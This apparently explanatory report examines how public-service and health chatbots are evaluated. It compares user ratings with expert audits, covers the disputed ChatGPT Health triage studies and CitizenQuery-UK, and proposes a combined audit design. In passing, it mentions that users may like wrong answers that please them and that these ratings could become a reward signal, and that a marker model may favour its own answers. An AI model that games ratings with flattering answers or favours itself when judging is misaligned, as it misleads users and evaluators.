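A fixed chatbot can still meet the last condition through later decisions. Staff may rewrite its instructions after complaints that it is too negative, or managers may compare two suppliers' models and buy the one with the higher satisfaction score. In the invented service, the two chatbots scored 84% and 88.4%. A manager who saw only those scores would choose the second, which misinforms 200 people in every 1,000.

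## How far can an expert audit be trusted?

An agency that distrusts its users' ratings can ask experts to check the answers, but the experts' figures can also mislead, because they depend on which cases the auditors choose, how they let the system answer, and whose judgment counts as correct. Researchers disputed all three in 2026 over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. One team reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than they required. Another team tested six other models on the same emergencies and found under-triage rates between 17% and 50%, depending on the format of the question and the answer.

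### Where the 52% came from

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. Each of these four factors had two settings, which gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 scenario versions, or 960 prompts in total.

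Every prompt required the chatbot to choose one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. It also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Three physicians set the right answers, assigning one level to each of 30 clear vignettes and two adjacent levels to each of 30 borderline ones. D was the only right answer for just four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each of these four had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%).

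The totals published in the study and in the reply to it imply the following count for each vignette.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged by ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 |

So the headline under-triage rate mostly reflects the asthma cases. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four textbook ones, namely stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding them to the original 64 would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the team picked, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general.

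The team also reported that ChatGPT Health's advice shifted when a friend or relative played the symptoms down. In the borderline cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and three of the 480 borderline answers recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe. In the clear cases, the reassurance made no significant difference.

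ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide, but the banner appeared for only four of the team's 14 vignettes in which the patient had suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient who had not identified a method, but for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had.

### The reply

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the test was more like an exam than a conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson had made a similar complaint, according to Medical Economics, saying that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single prompt.

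In their first study, Fraile Navarro's team used AI to write 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, then tested five leading models on them. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the scenarios were written as ordinary patient messages.

The difference was far larger in a test that used one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. Three models recommended emergency care in 10 of 75 attempts when they had to choose a letter, and in all 75 when they could answer in their own words. The other two, both versions of Claude, recommended it every time in both formats. This suggested that requiring a letter was causing failures that patients would never see.

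The second study used the original 60 vignettes and six models, and its results went the other way.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exam format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

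Free text improved the asthma answers in the first study but tripled under-triage of the emergencies in the second. An earlier version of the paper had attributed errors to the evaluation format rather than the models' capability. After the second study, the team added "only" to the title and withdrew the claim that natural conversation generally improves triage.

Part of the explanation is that the four-letter scale has no option for "today". In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two AI judges had to convert this advice into a letter based on its main recommendation, and they chose C. Every free-text answer they counted as under-triage of an emergency was a C.

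Whether that advice is safe may depend on how much of it the patient reads. A patient who follows all of it and has no ketone meter should end up in the emergency department, but one who stops reading at "get seen today" may book an appointment for the afternoon. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

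The team also questioned the answer key. A physician on the team reviewed 24 responses, chosen to include many hard ones, without seeing the AI judges' labels. The physician disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, had to go to the emergency department at once. If the physician is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses should not have been counted as misses.

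In a follow-up on 15 contested responses, the physician's own choice fell within the original answer key only six times. That result overstates the disagreement, since the team had picked some of the 15 because the physician disagreed with the key. A fairer summary is nine disagreements in about two dozen difficult cases. These disagreements also set the view of one physician, who is an author of the reply, against that of three who had worked from published guidelines.

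### What is left of each side's case

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the exam format can't fully explain the misses, because another model did much better in the same format. Fraile Navarro's team gave GPT-5.2 all 16 original versions of the symptom-only asthma case, word for word, and it recommended emergency care every time, while ChatGPT Health had done so once.

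Even that comparison depends on how the illness is described. On the team's own asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only four of 25 attempts (16%), compared with 100% on another description of the same illness that also required a letter answer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest judging ChatGPT Health on the plain version of each emergency, without the added social details. ChatGPT Health missed one of those four plain versions. This measure is too generous, because ChatGPT Health got the symptom-only asthma case right in its plain version but wrong in the other 15.

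Their data also support the original concern about friends who play symptoms down, though in a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions of the symptom-only DKA case without a friend's reassurance, but in only one of the eight with it. This shift is much more dangerous than the one Ramaswamy's team found in ChatGPT Health because it happened in a clear emergency.

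A third team repeated the original test on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that retrieves medical evidence before answering. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave it 960 prompts from the same benchmark. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, all of them in versions that gave only symptoms, and reassurance from a friend made no significant difference. But it over-triaged 68% of the cases that patients could safely manage at home, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health.

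Jia and colleagues strengthen the case that products perform differently on the same test. They can't show whether the test is a good one, because they reused the original study's four emergencies and answer key. Two of them, Omar and Klang, had also worked on that study.

The later tests available used different models or different cases, so they don't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight, and Grok 4.1 eleven.

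The findings that still stand from the original study are narrower than its headline but still serious. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health handled one kind of asthma attack less cautiously than guidelines advised, sent most people with minor problems to a doctor, and displayed its suicide banner erratically. The reply did not test the banner. It is still right that nobody should quote an under-triage rate without stating the format that produced it.

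### Testing a model and testing a service

Both teams tested how a model responded to a finished message. In real use, somebody has to write that message, understand the answer and act on it.

In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe giving nearly 1,300 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. According to eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, there were ten scenarios, including a headache after a night out drinking and a new mother who felt exhausted. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot, such as GPT-4o or Meta's Llama, or whatever they would normally use.

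The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. But *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that accuracy dropped sharply when people supplied the information. Participants who used a chatbot did no better than those who used more traditional methods.

Ranji, a specialist in patient safety, attributes the drop to both the people and the chatbots. People left out details or misinterpreted the first reply. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some ignored the advice. The chatbots sometimes focused on a single term or gave different answers to similar symptoms.

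Small losses at each step add up. Suppose that 80% of people mention the symptom that matters, the model gives the right advice to 95% of those who do, and 80% of the people who get the right advice understand and follow it. Then only 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 61%, reach the right decision this way. An audit of the model alone would report 95%. A perfect model would raise the overall figure by only three points, while getting everyone to mention the symptom would raise it to 76%.

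The trial also has limits. Its participants, like those in Shekar's experiment, were not ill, but they had a written summary of the relevant facts, which a real patient may not have. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one that asked better questions might draw out some of the details people leave out.

There is also evidence that tools can help real users. Xi (2026), in the medical news outlet 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues compared what patients intended to do with what they did after using an AI symptom checker. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health care more appropriately. Patients using symptom checkers usually answer a series of questions, which may help with the step where many of Bean's participants failed.

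Ramaswamy's team argued that their error rates were probably a minimum, because real patients write less complete messages than doctors do. The Bean trial supports that argument. But real patients can also answer questions, and in the exam format ChatGPT Health was instructed not to wait for answers. Vignettes therefore make the task easier in one way and harder in another, and nobody can tell from vignettes alone which effect is larger.

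Some newer tests give credit for clarifying questions. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), one user writes only "I feel dizzy", and the right response is a question that would narrow down the cause. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose also writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model's questions get the same answers before an expert judges the model's advice.

### Samples that are smaller than they look

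The Canadian auditors tested the tax chatbot Charlie on a very small sample of six questions, and it got two right. If the questions were a random sample, the 95% interval for Charlie's true accuracy would run from about 4% to 78%. A chatbot that was 4% accurate would have a one-in-40 chance of getting two or more right, and one that was 78% accurate would have the same chance of getting two or fewer. The other AI tools got five out of six, which gives an interval from about 36% to nearly 100%. The two intervals overlap widely.

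Ramaswamy's 64 emergency responses look much better, with an interval of about 39% to 64%. That calculation treats them as 64 separate cases, but they were 16 versions of each of four vignettes, and ChatGPT Health mostly gave the same answer to every version. A standard formula corrects for this:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number of versions of each vignette, and *r* measures how alike the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different vignettes) to 1 (identical). The counts in the first table give an *r* of about 0.6, so the effective sample is 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.6), or about six. The study therefore gives about as much information about the overall rate of missed emergencies as the Canadian auditors' six questions gave about Charlie.

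The estimate of *r* is rough because it comes from only four vignettes, but a better estimate would not justify the headline figure. One peer reviewer made the same point without the formula, noting that 960 prompts do not amount to 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the output.

Comparing versions of the same case is the best way to test whether a patient's race or a friend's reassurance changes the advice, because everything else stays the same. But these repetitions don't show how good the advice would be for illnesses the test didn't include.

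The mix of cases matters as much as the number. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models on 50 vignettes, 25 of which were emergencies. A tool that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%. Suppose a tool is right about 95% of emergencies and 60% of other cases. It would score 78% if half the cases were emergencies, but only 62% if one in 20 were, which may be closer to the proportion in a public service.

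Definitions can change the result too. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that the lowest under-triage rate in their review, 2%, may reflect a stricter definition limited to harm. The highest, 17%, came from the Finnish study, which counted any advice less urgent than the nurse's as under-triage.

### What agreement among raters proves

Auditors often defend an answer key by reporting how far the experts agreed. The usual measure is kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. It is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

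kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Fraile Navarro's first study, the two AI judges agreed on 94.7% of answers, with a kappa of 0.92. The agreement expected by chance was therefore about 33%, since (0.947 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) is 0.92.

The three physicians in Ramaswamy's study agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.90. But all three co-wrote the study, and they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled for each scenario. Their agreement shows that they applied the same material consistently, not that other doctors would have reached the same answers. On asthma, at least one other doctor reached a different answer.

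High overall agreement can also hide disagreement on difficult cases. The two AI judges in the second study disagreed on only 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes, but they agreed on just 13 of the 24 responses that the team selected to include difficult ones. If most cases are easy, raters can have an excellent kappa and still be unreliable on the borderline advice that most needs auditing.

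### A test with 22,000 questions

Software can write and mark far more questions than experts can. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions about British public services, each with an expected answer.

The team copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. For each page, they had a language model write nine questions and answers for imaginary people who differed in age, education, income, region and familiarity with technology. To make the questions sound natural, they modelled the phrasing on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. They then tested 11 models, most of them on 7,355 questions.

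The questions exposed some serious mistakes. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation whose staff led the work, reports that one model described a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. The same model gave a small charity a tax deadline without checking the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

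With 7,355 questions, the margin of error for a model's average score is only about half a percentage point, but this margin doesn't account for faults in the questions, the expected answers or the marking.

The expected answers came from a language model, and three people checked the same 100 pairs. Even if they had found all 100 to be correct, as many as 3% of the whole set, or more than 600 answers, could still be wrong. Some answers will also become wrong when the government changes a rule, and a chatbot that follows the new rule will then lose marks. The team acknowledges this and plans regular updates.

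Each page also produced the same number of questions, however many people read it, so the score is an average over the website's pages, not over the questions the public asks. All the questions are in English, although Welsh speakers use GOV.UK too. Every question has an answer on the site, so the set can't show what a chatbot does when official guidance doesn't cover someone's situation.

The marking is more complicated than a simple right or wrong. A small language model splits the chatbot's answer into separate claims and checks whether the expected answer supports each one. Suppose the expected answer contains five facts, and the chatbot makes eight claims, of which four are supported. Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. The final score combines them:

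2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 62%

True claims that come from a different GOV.UK page lower the score as much as false ones would. The recall formula can instead make the score too high, because it counts supported claims without checking how many different facts they cover. If an answer should contain five facts, a chatbot that stated one of them in five ways and omitted the other four would score 100%.

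Majithia and colleagues found few overlapping claims when they checked a sample, but their results suggest that the scores were inflated. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained, yet it averaged 87%. That average was possible only if the marker accepted at least 77% of its claims. If an expected answer had ten facts, the marker would have had to match about 21 of 27 claims to those ten facts, which could happen only if many claims overlapped or the marker was lenient.

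Llama 3.1 8B marked the answers and was also one of the 11 models tested. It came third on average score, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2, a far more capable model. The team warned that Llama may have favoured its own answers. They also reported that the automated marking agreed closely with human judgments in a sample of 100 outputs, but they gave no rate of agreement for the most important step, deciding whether a claim is supported.

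CitizenQuery-UK has also not yet tested models with search. GOV.UK Chat retrieves official pages before it answers, and this step does the most to keep a government chatbot accurate. The test's scores therefore suggest what people may hear from a general chatbot that doesn't look anything up, but they are not an audit of a government service.

### Systems and companies that mark themselves

In two studies, chatbots' confidence ratings did little to show which answers experts should check first. Ramaswamy's team asked ChatGPT Health for a confidence rating with every answer. The ratings averaged 79% when the triage was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for vignette difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found much the same in mental health cases. The chatbots reported high confidence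 in 95.6% of the available ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

Organisations that audit themselves have a different problem, because they choose the cases, the pass mark and the results to publish. The Canada Revenue Agency's 92% accuracy rate came from its own evaluators, who missed many incomplete answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) is a much larger self-audit. The company had physicians write answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses from the physicians and OpenAI's models, and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant highest.

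OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew which answers came from AI. That knowledge can change doctors' marks, as it seems to have done in Shekar's experiment. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it does not give the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether the share fell from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.3%. It says the new model is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, but gives no under-triage rate for emergencies, although Ramaswamy's team had published one four months earlier.

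## How can a public service use both measures together?

A public service needs ratings to learn how people feel it treats them, and it needs audits to learn whether its answers are right. It learns more from both if experts check a sample that includes liked, disliked and unrated answers. The results show how accurate the service is overall and whether the answers users like are more likely to be right.

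### Why users should have a say

People who owe tax or need a benefit can't switch to another provider, so ratings are one of the few ways they can object to a service that confuses them, patronises them or keeps them waiting. They are the authority on those matters, and a benefits specialist can't overrule a claimant who says a chatbot's manner was humiliating.

An accurate service helps only the people who use it. The Government of Canada reports that about 0.5% of visitors to its unemployment insurance pages followed a banner inviting them to try AI Answers. On health pages, fewer than 0.05% did, though many visitors may have already found what they needed.

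Suppose a public service can offer either a slow chatbot that is right 95% of the time or a quick one that is right 85% of the time. Of every 100 people with a question, 40 would wait for the slow chatbot if the service offered it, and 60 would use the quick one. The slow chatbot would give 38 people a correct answer and two a wrong one, while the quick one would give 51 a correct answer and nine a wrong one. The better choice depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

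Users also run into failures that auditors didn't think to test for. In the Dutch triage study, patients complained that they couldn't enter all their symptoms, which was a likely cause of unsafe advice. Visitors to Canada.ca, the Canadian government's website, leave up to 4,000 comments every weekday, and the site's guidance is that teams should build their test questions from these comments.

### Why users' approval is not enough

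A claimant who believes a wrong answer from a benefits chatbot may lose money or later have to repay it to the office that misinformed her. She couldn't see the mistake, so her thumbs-up doesn't excuse it. The person who gives the rating may not be the one at risk, as when a parent asks about a child's fever. The government wrote the rules and employs people who understand them, so it can check an answer far more easily than a claimant can.

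Supporters of ratings can fairly object that experts sometimes fail an answer for leaving out a detail that would have made no difference to the user. Auditors can deal with this by recording how much harm each error could do.

An agency shouldn't average satisfaction and accuracy into one score, because a service with 90% satisfaction and 70% accuracy would then score the same as one with 70% satisfaction and 90% accuracy. The Government Digital Service had a better rule for GOV.UK Chat. It set six quality criteria and aimed for each new version to improve at least one without making any other worse. If satisfaction were a seventh criterion, the same rule would block a change that pleased users but made the answers less accurate.

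### A combined audit in five steps

1. **Attach each rating to an answer.** The service gives every answer an ID number and stores any thumbs-up or thumbs-down with it, along with the topic and the version of the chatbot.
2. **Sample three groups.** Every month or quarter, someone outside the chatbot team draws answers at random from those that users liked, disliked and did not rate.
3. **Hide the ratings from the markers.** An expert who knows that a user was unhappy may look harder for a fault, which would make ratings seem better at finding errors than they are.
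4. **Weight each group by its size.** The auditors multiply each group's accuracy by its share of all answers and add up the results.
5. **Weight the errors by harm.** A broken link and a missed emergency shouldn't count equally.

Markers need the whole conversation to judge an answer, but they should not see a user's closing remark such as "thanks, that's great", which reveals the user's satisfaction as clearly as a thumbs-up.

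### The audit with numbers

A chatbot might give 100,000 answers in a quarter, with users rating 2% of them and 80% of those ratings being positive. These figures are plausible. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers rated about 0.6% of a coding assistant's replies, and 2% of their conversations included a rating. *Who's in Charge?* reports that about three-quarters of the thumbs ratings for Claude in October and November 2024 were positive.

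Experts then mark 1,000 answers, with these results:

| | Liked | Disliked | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,600 | 400 | 98,000 |
| Answers audited | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Correct in the audit | 85 (85%) | 180 (60%) | 432 (72%) |
| Estimated wrong answers in the whole group | 240 | 160 | 27,440 |

Among the rated answers, accuracy is 80% × 85% + 20% × 60%, or 80%. Satisfaction is also 80%, so an agency that audited only rated answers would find that its two figures agreed perfectly. But rated answers are only 2% of the total. Accuracy across the whole service is:

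1.6% × 85% + 0.4% × 60% + 98% × 72% = 72.2%

The agency would have expected 20,000 wrong answers, but there were about 27,800. Experts found 697 of the 1,000 audited answers correct, but without weighting, 69.7% underestimates the service's accuracy because the auditors deliberately checked a large number of disliked answers.

The 72.2% estimate of overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,000 answers would have a margin of about 2.8 points, but would include only about 16 liked answers and four disliked ones, too few for the agency to learn how ratings relate to accuracy.

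### What the ratings are worth

The same audit measures item-level association. Applying the audited percentages to all 2,000 rated answers gives this table:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 1,360 | 240 | 1,600 |
| Disliked | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |

Users disliked 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones, so their ratings give some indication of whether an answer is correct. But the correlation is only 0.25, and users liked 60% of the wrong answers.

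The gap in accuracy between liked and disliked answers is 25 points, with a margin of error of about nine points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. However, the result applies only to people who leave ratings. About 98% of answers went unrated, and nobody knows whether the users who received them would have been better or worse at noticing mistakes.

An agency should also calculate the gap separately for each topic, because it may be wide for questions about office addresses and close to zero for questions about savings. If liked answers on a topic are correct less often than disliked ones, users are probably liking wrong answers that tell them what they want to hear, and the agency should keep those ratings out of any reward signal.

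### Counting harm as well as errors

Suppose the agency is choosing between two versions of its chatbot. In every 1,000 answers, version A makes 270 minor errors and 8 serious ones, while version B makes 180 minor errors and 20 serious ones. Version B is more accurate, at 80% against 72.2%. But if a serious error does as much harm as 50 minor ones, version A's errors do as much harm as 670 minor errors, and version B's as much as 1,180.

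The choice of 50 is a value judgment, and the agency should make it before seeing the results. But the exact number may not matter much, because Version A does less harm as long as a serious error counts for more than 7.5 minor ones. Most people would accept that if "serious" means losing a benefit or missing an emergency.

Finding rare errors requires larger samples. If experts check 600 unrated answers and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or some 500 dangerous answers a quarter. The agency is more likely to find them if it samples extra answers on risky topics, such as medicines or tax penalties. It then has to weight each topic by its share of all answers when estimating the overall rate.

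### The statistics behind the design

Statisticians call this approach double sampling or two-phase sampling. They measure many items with a cheap but unreliable method and a few with an expensive, accurate one, then use the accurate measurements to estimate the error in the cheap ones. According to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Tenenbein worked out in 1970 how large the two samples should be for a given cost and precision.

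Most answers have no rating, so ratings don't quite fit this method, and the unrated answers need a group of their own. An AI judge can cheaply score every answer, including the unrated ones, and experts can then correct its scoring with a method called prediction-powered inference.

For example, suppose an AI judge passes 80% of the answers that experts have not marked. On the 600 answers that experts have marked, the judge passes 81% and the experts pass 72%. The judge's pass rate is nine points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the unmarked answers is 80% − 9 points, or 71%. This is slightly below the experts' 72% because the judge passes a slightly larger share of the sample, which suggests that those answers are a little better than the rest. The GOV.UK Chat team already has both automated and expert marks, so it could combine them this way.

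The correction may add little if the auditors have already used the judge's scores to choose which answers to check. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on collections of answers that people had already marked. The simplest method sorts the answers into ten groups by the AI judge's score, checks the same proportion of each group, and weights the results by group size. Adding the best correction to this method reduced the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far estimates are from the true value, by only another 1% to 5%. The paper recommends the simple method as a starting point.

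They also found that checking some groups more heavily could help, but it backfired when the AI judge was confident about answers where human verdicts varied. The invented audit also checks one group, the disliked answers, more heavily, but it does so to compare them with liked ones.

An agency that corrects user ratings by statistics alone, without experts, may still misjudge quality by a wide margin unless it knows roughly how users give feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested such corrections in a simulation where unhappy users were often more likely to leave feedback. The raw share of positive ratings was 25 to 43 points away from true quality. Their best method came within 4 to 13 points when they gave it rough information about how often users click and how far thumbs-down clicks outnumber thumbs-up clicks. Without that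 information, it missed by 22 to 33 points.

They also cite a real chatbot whose ratings suggested 34% quality when their method put it at 83%. In the invented audit, by contrast, the ratings overstate quality because the rated answers are better than the rest. An agency can't tell whether its own ratings are too high or too low without checking some unrated answers.

Morandi and Viswanathan define quality as whether a person would find the answer satisfactory, so even a perfect correction of this kind would estimate what users who gave no feedback would have said, not how often the answers were accurate. If those users can't spot errors either, the agency still needs experts to check the answers.

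### When a thumbs-down should trigger a review

In the invented audit, reviewing 100 disliked answers would find about 40 errors, compared with 28 for 100 unrated answers. A thumbs-down is therefore a good way to choose answers for repair, especially if the user also gives a reason, as the Canada.ca guidance suggests. A benefits expert should review an answer about benefits that a user calls incorrect, but an editor alone may be able to fix one that a user calls unclear.

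The review should also look for other answers with the same error. If the chatbot took a wrong deadline from an outdated web page, it has probably given the same deadline to other people, most of whom did not complain. Staff can search the logs for every answer that used the page, correct the page and, where they have contact details, tell the people affected.

However, reviewing disliked answers can't replace the random sample. Staff who checked all 400 of them would find 160 errors, 0.6% of the total. If they published the result as the chatbot's accuracy, they would report 60% instead of the true 72%. Statisticians call this verification bias, the distortion from checking only the cases that a first test has flagged. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* credits Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that an analysis must allow for it.

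### Why it is better to ask later

An instant rating partly reflects what the user expects to happen. The Canadian Digital Service reported that in the first AI Answers trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit a government office. Some of them may have had to call the following week. A public service could survey users later to find out whether they called, and check telephone records to see whether calls about the same subject fell.

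The best time to ask users depends on when the outcome becomes clear. For a benefit claim, this is after the decision letter arrives. For a pupil, it might be a week after the lesson, and a short test would be more informative than a survey. Survey questions should be about facts, such as "Did the office ask you for anything the chatbot hadn't mentioned?"

In triage, hospital records are a better follow-up than a second survey. In other services, a late survey can supplement an audit but can't replace it, because some mistakes are discovered only after the survey.

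To run a follow-up survey, a service needs a way to contact people. AI Answers blocks questions that contain personal information, so it would have to ask separately for an email address. The service should also invite users at random. Canada.ca recommends showing a survey to a random selection of a chatbot's users and comparing their success with that of people who used only the web pages. Random selection makes the invitation fairer, but people still answer during the visit, before they know how things turned out.

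### Who should run the audit, and what it might cost

In its description of a conference session on AI Answers, FWD50 argues for building expert checks into a service instead of adding an audit after launch. The experts came from 15 departments and found problems that an outsider might have missed. Canada's employment department discovered that its website had outdated instructions for submitting forms, and the Treasury Board Secretariat found instructions that weren't in plain language. A chatbot that repeats an outdated page would pass a check against that page, so the people checking its answers need to know how the service actually works.

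People who mark their own department's service may be lenient, as the Canada Revenue Agency's evaluators were about completeness. A sensible compromise is to have departmental experts do the routine marking, a separate office draw the sample and keep users' ratings hidden from the markers, and an outside auditor re-mark some answers each year. The auditor should also add test queries, because a sample of real conversations may contain few rare but dangerous cases.

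Neither the British nor the Canadian team appears to have published the cost of its expert marking, but it can be roughly estimated. If an expert takes 15 minutes per answer and costs $100 an hour, marking 1,000 answers costs $25,000, or $100,000 a year if done every quarter. According to Nardi, the Canada Revenue Agency spent $13.67 million on salaries for its old chatbot, Charlie, over about six years, or roughly $2.3 million a year. The audit would have added about 4% to that. Complex tax questions might take an hour each, which would raise the figure to about 17%, but the agency could lower the cost by marking fewer answers.

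### What official guidance asks services to measure

Recent guidance in Britain, Canada and the United States generally calls for some checking of answers and some user feedback. It doesn't appear to require services to compare the two for the same answers.

Canada comes closest to using the two measures together. In February, the Government of Canada (2026) announced design guidance for departments that build their own AI help tools. The guidance's measures of success include users' reports and rated accuracy, so a team that followed it would have nearly all the data for a combined audit.

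In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the main rules. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must test the system before launch, monitor it afterwards with periodic human review where feasible, and give users a way to submit feedback where appropriate. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must also examine its impact assessment. A separate federal requirement is to survey users of designated services.

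The memo sets no minimum accuracy rate. Its rules for high-impact AI cover systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when they base decisions on it in uses such as medical diagnosis and risk assessment. Some public chatbots, such as one that only explains tax rules, may not qualify. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them.

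The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* tells teams to set performance measures for the accuracy of a model's outputs. The government's *AI Playbook Posters* add that a trained and qualified person should review outputs and that teams should act on user feedback.

Civil servants who test software also wrote a shared framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. It recommends more rigorous testing where errors could do more harm, possibly including an external audit before the riskiest systems go live. A trial version came out in June 2025, according to the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) blog post *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). Departments can adapt the framework, so it is not a binding standard.

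The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, gives satisfaction a larger role. In its invented example of a chatbot on a government website, the two main questions are whether users became more satisfied and whether calls to the help centre fell. A separate programme of randomised testing checks the accuracy of the answers. The evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed to higher satisfaction and fewer calls, and that more people received the information they needed.

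That last conclusion needs the accuracy results, which are missing from the example. Convincing wrong answers from the chatbot could also raise satisfaction and reduce calls. The evaluators list more accurate information as one possible reason for the improvements, but they mainly collect usage counts, surveys and interviews with the website team.

Another example in the same guidance shows how to check the quality of the work. Civil servants write briefing notes with or without an AI tool, and an independent expert scores a random selection without knowing which notes had AI help. In the invented results, the tool cuts the average time per note from 4 hours 55 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes, and the quality score is 80% with the tool and 81% without it. Evaluators could ask an independent expert to score the old and new chatbots' answers in the same way, then report the scores alongside satisfaction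 and call numbers.
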